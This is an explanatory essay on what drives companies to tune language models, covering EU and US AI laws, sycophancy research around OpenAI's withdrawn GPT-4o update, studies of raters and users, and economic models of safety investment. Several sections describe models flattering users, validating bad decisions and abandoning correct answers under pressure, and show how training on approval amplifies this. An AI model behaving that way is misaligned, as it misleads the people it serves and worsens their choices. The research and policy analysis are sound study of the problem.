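The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could eventually create a broader reason to tune models. They cover systems used for tasks such as hiring and deciding who gets credit, and require suitable accuracy, reliable performance, good training data and human oversight. If a hiring assistant built on a language model favours confident applicants over qualified ones, expert feedback might help correct this. But the main duties fall on the company that sells the hiring assistant, which often isn't the company that trained the model.

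The European Union has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement. Systems already on sale by those dates are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

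A developer may still tune with these rules in mind, since business customers signing long contracts will want models they can use in 2028. But a duty that won't apply for another year or more explains little of what companies have spent so far.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates what companies' companion chatbots say. The law defines these as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, and it isn't obvious how courts will treat general assistants that some people use for company.

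Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. For users they know are minors, operators must give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

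Tuning can help an operator comply with the rules on suicide and sexual content. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" might miss a user who says everyone would be better off without them, while a well-trained model could detect the meaning. But the law doesn't require retraining. An operator could instead use a classifier that interrupts the conversation with a helpline number, and the break reminder needs only a timer.

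Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 10,000 people each proved an injury from one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million. Unlike many fines in other AI laws, this amount grows with the number of people harmed.

SB 243 can't have required OpenAI's work with clinicians on suicide and self-harm, though it might encourage tuning of that kind. OpenAI deployed the retrained model ten days before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The legislature had passed the bill in September, so OpenAI could have been preparing for it, but the company already had other reasons to act.

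### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

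New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

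A developer can't meet a reporting deadline by tuning its model. It might use tuning to carry out its published plan, for example by training a model to refuse help with biological weapons. It would have to keep the promises in that plan, but SB 53 lets it choose which promises to make.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has also tried to influence models through its purchases. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They should also be politically neutral, so developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

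Both principles concern what a model says, which human-feedback tuning can affect. Since a reward model picks up its raters' views, a developer could recruit raters with more varied politics, or ask raters to reward answers that people on both sides of an issue would consider fair.

However, the order also allows sellers to comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications, test results or other documents. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies heavily on such documents. A seller that breaks the terms of its contract could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order doesn't apply to models sold only to private customers, but a developer may prefer to tune one model for everyone rather than maintain a separate federal version.

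### Paperwork or better training

Critics can fairly object that most of these Western rules reward good documentation more than good training. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a detailed plan and reports promptly may comply fully even if its model is mediocre, but a developer with no published plan breaks the law however good its model is. If the compliance budget is fixed, such rules might even lead developers to spend less on raters and more on lawyers.

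SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident adds to the problem. Its critical incidents are mostly catastrophic harms, thefts of model weights or losses of control that lead to injury or death, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot usually wouldn't qualify, nor would ordinary bad medical advice. The EU's broader definition includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health.

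Defenders of the rules reply that disclosure gives developers a financial reason to fix poor behaviour. A regulator that receives three reports about the same failure can ask why the developer hasn't fixed it, and customers and plaintiffs may ask too if the reports become public. Retraining the model is then cheaper than explaining a fourth incident. Audits help because an outsider may notice a gap that employees have learned to ignore. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan, the company can pass more easily by promising less.

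Fines strengthen this reply more in Europe than in the United States. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for a developer that meets the law's $500 million threshold. If OpenAI's clinicians cost $3.4 million, as in the rough estimate above, their work cost more than three times that fine. A company would need some other reason to pay for it, such as the risk of lawsuits.

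The European Union's 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to correct an AI system that breaks the rules, if the same company or group also made the general-purpose model behind it. If the company disobeys, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. If only retraining could fix the problem, it would soon cost less than the penalties. But the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so developers have had little time to see whether it will use them.

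Developers rarely say in public that a legal duty led them to change their training, though such direct evidence would settle much of this question. In January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok had made sexualized images of real people, the social network X announced that it would block some of those requests in places where the images were illegal. The announcement tied a product change to the law, but a filter that blocks requests by location requires no retraining. In November 2025, four months after Trump's order, Anthropic described how it uses reinforcement learning to make Claude politically even-handed. Its post didn't mention the order, and Anthropic had worked on even-handedness before then.

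Companies have a reason not to disclose that they retrained a model to comply with a law, because doing so invites people to ask whether the previous version violated it.

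## The objection that paying customers reward flattery

Each explanation so far gives companies a reason to train models that serve people better. Critics reply that the commercial motive can also make models worse for their users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a café. If the answer is enthusiastic, the user may click thumbs-up and come back the next day to plan the menu. The company can record both, but if the café fails two years later, nobody connects the failure with the answer.

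Users' approval and return visits are much easier to measure than how much they benefit. A company that tunes its model on what it can measure may therefore teach it to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, a behavior known as sycophancy. The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained its updates with reinforcement learning, using a score that combined rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users liked the answers. For the April update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they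 weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

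OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that. OpenAI gave the details about rewards and testers in its second explanation, on 2 May.

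Neither explanation mentions that the update brought people back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in November in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. Four employees said that users who tried the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. The reporters give no figure for the increase in return visits, so outsiders can't tell how large a gain outweighed that objection.

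OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return to a product because it is useful, but they also return because it flatters them, and a count of visits can't separate the two. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but the result is still a good reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit.

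GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI accepted some flattery because going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

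Reinforcement learning can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers, provide realistic numbers. They examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. The answer that the visitor preferred was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. When the answers differed, visitors therefore chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time:

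28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8) ≈ 0.59

Suppose a reward model learns this preference, and a language model has to choose between a flattering answer and an honest one that are equally good in other ways. Under the standard formula for preference data, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points for flattery. If β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best solution multiplies the odds of flattering by e^(0.36/β). If the starting model flatters half the time, the results are:

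| Weight of the drift penalty (β) | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the model flatters about as often as the raters preferred flattery. With a weaker penalty, it flatters nearly every time, even though four in ten raters would have chosen the honest answer. Training favors higher-scoring answers, so a small advantage for flattery is enough to cause this if it appears in every conversation.

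A reward for accuracy can cancel this effect, but the result is sensitive to that reward's weight. Suppose a second reward gives the honest answer a lead of 0.5 points. The honest answer is then ahead by 0.14 overall, and with β at 0.1 the model flatters in about 20% of cases. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.11 and the share rises to about 75%. The example is much simpler than real training, but it shows how several modest changes by OpenAI could have produced a noticeably different model.

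### What raters reward

Early evidence that raters favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument if the user claimed to like it, and all sometimes abandoned correct answers when challenged. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

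"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether preference data could be responsible for flattery. It uses 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, with the answers labeled by GPT-4 on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater had chosen. But the effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

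Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time. This reward model was trained partly on AI feedback, although people made the judgements about helpfulness. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

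Later research suggests that the problem depends heavily on who rates the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of preference data, measuring how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from five countries to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so it wasn't a preference for sycophancy. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing its raters and examples carefully, although that costs more than counting clicks.

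Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference data is the main cause of sycophancy. They studied three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions trained only on example answers already scored at least 92% as high as the versions trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of how readily a model validates people seeking advice, the large increase came earlier, when training on example answers raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

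These results weaken the claim that sycophancy comes mainly from raters' votes, but human-feedback tuning could still be a cause, because it also includes training on example answers that people write. They also suggest that developers bear more of the responsibility, since developers choose the examples. None of the three models learned from millions of clicks on a commercial product, so the study can't show how such clicks would affect sycophancy.

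### What flattery does to users, and for the product

The critics' argument also requires that people like flattery enough to return for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then gave some participants flattering advice about a personal conflict and others critical advice. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat.

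| Effect of flattering advice, in points on roughly seven-point scales | Imagined conflict, advice in a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, advice labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
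| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by 25%, reduced their willingness to make amends by 10% and raised their wish to return by 13%. This is what the critics fear, because flattery made the advice worse and the product more appealing. Users may not notice the flattery, since participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

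However, the experiments had no neutral adviser. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they instructed the critical model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have been avoiding harsh criticism more than seeking praise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by including a neutral model. In one experiment, 500 people chatted briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, then chose one to continue with. The flattering model was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

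In a separate trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to a flattering model about personal problems for three weeks ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral model. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

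### The pull of public rankings

Developers also tune for public approval because a high place in a well-known ranking is good advertising. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the version that people could download. The experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site ranked it.

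The drop shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for voters, although length and tone probably mattered as well as flattery. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release, and that the site let some developers publish only their best results. Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even without flattery. If 27 models were equally good and their scores had random errors of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

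Voters' tastes also influence which version wins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user on the site made a mistaken claim about morality or a personal conflict, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often. A developer that released whichever version ranked highest on the site would be selecting for agreement with users in the conversations where it does the most harm.

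### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some customers demanded a flattering model, GPT-4o, by name. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Users protested again when the company announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

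By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, but the real number may have been several times higher, since ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. The figure also understates demand because only subscribers could still choose the model. Still, OpenAI gave up a product that some of its most devoted customers were paying for. It was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o, so the decision doesn't show that flattery had stopped being popular.

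### Would a patient company train against it?

Defenders of the market argue that flattery hurts business in the long run. A user who loses money on a bad idea may blame the chatbot that praised it, and other users may stop believing its compliments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes one user who had been "deeply convinced" by its flattery that a project would succeed. But users reported a loss of trust in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and some defended the flattery as therapeutic.

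A short test can easily miss this kind of damage. Suppose an honest model loses 5% of its subscribers each month and a flattering one loses 5.5%. After two weeks, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, which a small A/B test would probably not detect. After a year, the honest model has 54% of its original subscribers left and the flattering one 51%. A company that started with 20 million subscribers would keep over 600,000 more of them with the honest model, so a patient company would accept fewer thumbs-up clicks today.

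*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary version already gave 63% more arguments for the option the user was leaning towards than against it. Users found a second version, instructed to be more sycophantic, slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this last result could be chance.

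The ordinary chatbot also did less harm than most experts expected. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite inclinations further apart. The ordinary chatbot instead brought their decisions closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it supplied useful information along with the encouragement. The more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit. The decisions were mostly economic and involved little emotion, so the result is less reassuring about quarrels with a partner or thoughts of suicide.

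Customers can dislike extra flattery without wanting less than they already get. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested both more and less flattery by having 200 people each discuss public policy with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be more agreeable. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% correct, the ordinary version with 60%, and the most agreeable version with 9%.

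People who talked to the accurate version gave it an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also rated it lower for trust and respect. The two more agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one. Participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its honesty, since the instructions changed both. But a company looking only at the ratings would have a clear reason to keep any flattery already in its model, though no reason to add more.

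Together, these experiments suggest that the market limits sycophancy without eliminating it. Customers punish ridiculous flattery, as they did with HH, but tolerate or even prefer a moderate amount. If users can't recognize moderate flattery, it won't hurt a company's reputation much.

Competition and short-term targets also make it hard for a company to wait a year for a benefit to appear. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a set of goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, ten weeks away.

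### Changes in newer models

OpenAI reduced sycophancy after the failed update. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. The drop is good evidence that a developer can train against flattery when it decides to, though OpenAI designed the test as well as the model.

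Comparisons across the industry show less progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. The average has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is not statistically significant. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop praising absurd ideas and still give a one-sided answer to an ordinary question.

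New features may also undo some of the gains from training. Many assistants now remember facts about their users, which makes them more convenient and gives people a reason to stay. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question made 14 models about 7 percentage points more likely, on average, to agree when they shouldn't. A developer that never tests a model with such profiles will underestimate how much it flatters regular customers.

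### The data that would settle it

Only developers have enough users to find out whether honesty is profitable. A developer could randomly assign several hundred thousand consenting users to its ordinary model or to an equally capable one trained to flatter less, and follow both groups for at least a year. Both models would have to be equally warm, so that users weren't just reacting to coldness. The developer would compare thumbs-up clicks and return visits in the first weeks with renewals and cancellations at the end.

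If the less flattering model got worse ratings at first but kept more subscribers, the defenders would be right that patience is enough. If it got worse ratings and also kept fewer subscribers, the critics would be right, and better long-term forecasting wouldn't help, because the company would lose revenue for as long as it stayed honest. The result might differ between people who use the model for coding, where flattery soon causes visible errors, and people who use it for companionship.

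Renewals alone wouldn't show whether users were better off, since someone can happily pay for bad advice for years. The developer would also need to ask users months later what they did with the advice and how it turned out, and have independent researchers check a sample of the answers.

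## The objection that companies will invest too little and in the wrong failures

A company could avoid training its model to flatter users, plan years ahead and still spend less on tuning than the public would want. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners. The developer collects its fee, while the victims, who may never have used the chatbot, lose their savings. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. If training the model to refuse such requests would cost $5 million and prevent $50 million of fraud, but save the developer only $1 million in complaints and legal bills, a developer that cares only about profit won't do it. Critics add that the company will spend most of its tuning budget on failures that customers can see.

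### Harm to people outside the sale

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI is likely to produce many externalities. When a court buys software that predicts who will reoffend, for example, biased predictions mostly harm defendants, who had no say in the purchase. Other harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, build up from many companies' products, so it is hard to hold any one company responsible. Harms can also fall on future generations, who can't sue or switch to another company.

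Askell and colleagues also cite Microsoft's call for laws requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. Without such laws, or liability for misuse, a company might spend more on safeguards than it earned from them.

They treat companies as purely profit-seeking to examine a bad case, but don't think the description is accurate. Employees often care what their products do to people, which usually makes a company more cautious. They also warn that describing companies as driven only by profit can help make them that way.

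### How much safety data a deployer would buy

How far spending falls short depends on who pays for accidents and who gains from preventing them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) analyzes this mathematically for one developer that supplies a model to several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. The paper contains no data from real companies.

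The developer first decides how much safety data, which can include human feedback, to collect. Each deployer then negotiates a fee for using the model, adds its own safety data and competes for customers. How much data a deployer wants depends on four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Avoidable accident costs per unit sold, before any extra safety training |
| A | How sharply the deployer's profit falls as its cost per unit rises |
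| λ | Cost of one safety example |
| β | How quickly extra examples reduce accidents |

Multiplying b by A gives the profit the deployer would lose to avoidable accidents if nobody collected any extra data. With k examples, the loss falls to bA/k^β, but the examples cost λk. The total is lowest when

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If β is 1, bA is $1 million and each example costs $1, the deployer buys 1,000 examples, the square root of a million. It spends $1,000 on data and loses another $1,000 to accidents. One more example would cost $1 and prevent slightly less than $1 of losses, so the deployer stops.

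If accidents become four times as expensive, the deployer only doubles its data, to 2,000 examples, because each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The 2,000th prevents only a quarter as many as the 1,000th. Lawsuits and fines can therefore raise safety spending, but by a smaller proportion than they raise the cost of accidents. The size of the increase depends on β. If β were 0.25, the same rise in accident costs would roughly triple the data.

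The deployer collects only the examples it still needs after counting the developer's. The developer's examples are less specific to the deployer's business, so n of them are worth only n^ρ of the deployer's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of the deployer's, so a deployer that needs 1,000 collects the other 900 itself. If the developer has supplied enough for every deployer, the deployers collect nothing.

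### Why the developer may stop short

Data that the developer collects improves the model for every deployer, so its value grows with the number of deployers. This gives a large developer a strong reason to invest. But the developer earns money from the improvement only through the fees it negotiates, and each deployer keeps part of the gain.

Suppose 100 deployers each want 1,000 examples, every example costs $1, and ρ is still 0.5. The developer charges a subscription and has enough bargaining power to keep half of what its model adds to each deployer's profit. According to Tsoy's formulas, it will collect about 625 examples. At that point, another example would save each deployer two cents, or $2 in total, but the developer would get back only half of that, which just covers the example's $1 cost.

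The companies' combined profit would be highest if the developer went on to about 2,500 examples. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for the extra work, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has spent the money. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. Charging by the amount of text processed makes the problem worse, because the fee then raises the cost of every sale and the developer recovers even less.

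In this example, the developer's restraint wastes money but doesn't make any chatbot less safe, because each deployer collects 975 examples of its own instead of 950 and ends up with the same total. Safety suffers only when the developer's data alone covers what deployers want, because they then have no reason to make up a shortfall. With these numbers, that would take more than about 4,000 deployers.

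However, the model overestimates what small deployers can do, because it assumes that every deployer can collect data and retrain the language model at the same cost per example. An insurer might manage this, but a hotel with a booking assistant probably couldn't, and any problem the developer left unfixed would affect the hotel's guests.

### Competition among deployers

Competition can have the opposite effect, pushing deployers to invest more than would maximize their industry's total profit. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less because the rivals lose them.

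The difference can be large. Suppose ten deployers sell partly interchangeable products, with a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each wants 1,000 safety examples, the formulas imply that the industry's profit would be highest with 500. What Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of customers' benefits and companies' profits, would be highest with about 970. With only five deployers, market welfare would be highest with about 1,035, so competition would leave safety spending slightly too low.

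Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, which is the main concern in this debate. Including that harm usually justifies a higher level of safety, but not always, because better safety lowers costs and so increases sales. If some accidents are unavoidable, more sales lead to more accidents.

Adding competitors does not always help either. Each new competitor takes some of the others' sales, which leaves them with less profit to protect from accidents, so each invests less in preventing them. Deployers may spend more than is ideal for the industry and still spend less than they would with fewer competitors.

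### Standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy examined several ways a government could raise the level of safety.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for deployers | Rises if the standard is above what they already do | Lower profits, and some may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the developer | Never falls, but may not rise | The developer may leave the market if the standard is too strict |
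| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety data | Rises if they go to whichever party is adding the last examples | Public money |

A standard for the developer can have little effect. In the example above, the developer would need a million examples to match the 1,000 that each deployer wants. Any lower requirement would save the deployers money without making their products safer. Paying three-quarters of the deployers' data costs would work better. It would double the amount of data, as would making accidents four times as expensive.

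Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer charges more to cover the risk. Adding new liability gives the companies another reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they invest. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

A related model gives a more worrying result. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a developer that builds a model and a specialist company that adapts it. They found that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the two split revenue equally, the results are:

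| Legal minimum | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A legal minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the companies already reach 0.50 without it. Once the law obliges the deployer to reach 0.49, the developer can do nothing and still collect its half of the revenue, leaving the deployer to do all the work for almost no profit.

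When the law covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Without the law, each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the resulting revenue. Both would gain by promising to do more, but the deployer moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

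Weak rules never backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes this difference from the earlier paper to that paper's simpler cost formula. The earlier paper also doesn't directly model competition among deployers or the details of bargaining. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the effect, so neither result is a forecast. The earlier paper's warning about weak rules is still useful for legislators who plan to regulate only the final product, and regulating both companies would close the loophole.

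Both models leave out a lot. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophic risks. A disaster that has never happened might not appear in the data, and its cost could exceed everything the company owns. Tsoy also assumes that the developer suffers no direct damage to its reputation and, in the main version, has no liability for accidents. Those assumptions might suit a little-known supplier, but OpenAI sells ChatGPT under its own name and faces dozens of injury suits. Tsoy's model probably understates how much a developer like OpenAI would spend.

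### Racing to release

Rivalry between developers is a separate problem. Suppose two developers are each considering three more months of safety work. If both do the work, each earns $10 billion. If neither does, accidents damage the whole industry and each earns $8 billion. If only one does, its rival releases first and earns $12 billion, while the careful company earns $6 billion. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by skipping the work, so they end up with $8 billion each instead of $10 billion.

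Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. It differs from the externality problem because the companies would prefer the safer outcome. Competition can still benefit the public in other ways, such as lower prices, and companies can agree to maintain a level of safety while competing on everything else. They are more likely to keep to such an agreement if they trust one another, would lose little by being the only careful company, and would gain little by cheating.

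The argument assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. They also ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make it too expensive to sell unsafe drugs. If so, competition among AI developers is dangerous mainly while those pressures remain weak.

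Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message to OpenAI's staff showed the pressure to move quickly, but that pressure doesn't always reduce spending on human feedback. A developer that needs a better product by the end of the year may buy more preference data, since it improves the product cheaply. The developer is more likely to cut work that delays the release without making the model more attractive, such as a long search for rare failures.

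### Which safety research companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some evidence of what companies focused on. The researchers found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published from January 2022 to July 2024, that were relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each paper in one category. They also judged whether companies had a reason to pursue each kind of work because it would help their reputation, prepare them for regulation or make their products more useful.

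| Research area | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes models much more useful and less likely to give offensive or illegal answers |
| Explaining models' internal workings | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical staff and may help satisfy rules on explaining decisions |
| Handling unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Avoids embarrassing failures and allows higher-stakes uses |
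| Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 (11%) | Helps companies show regulators and the public that a model is safe |
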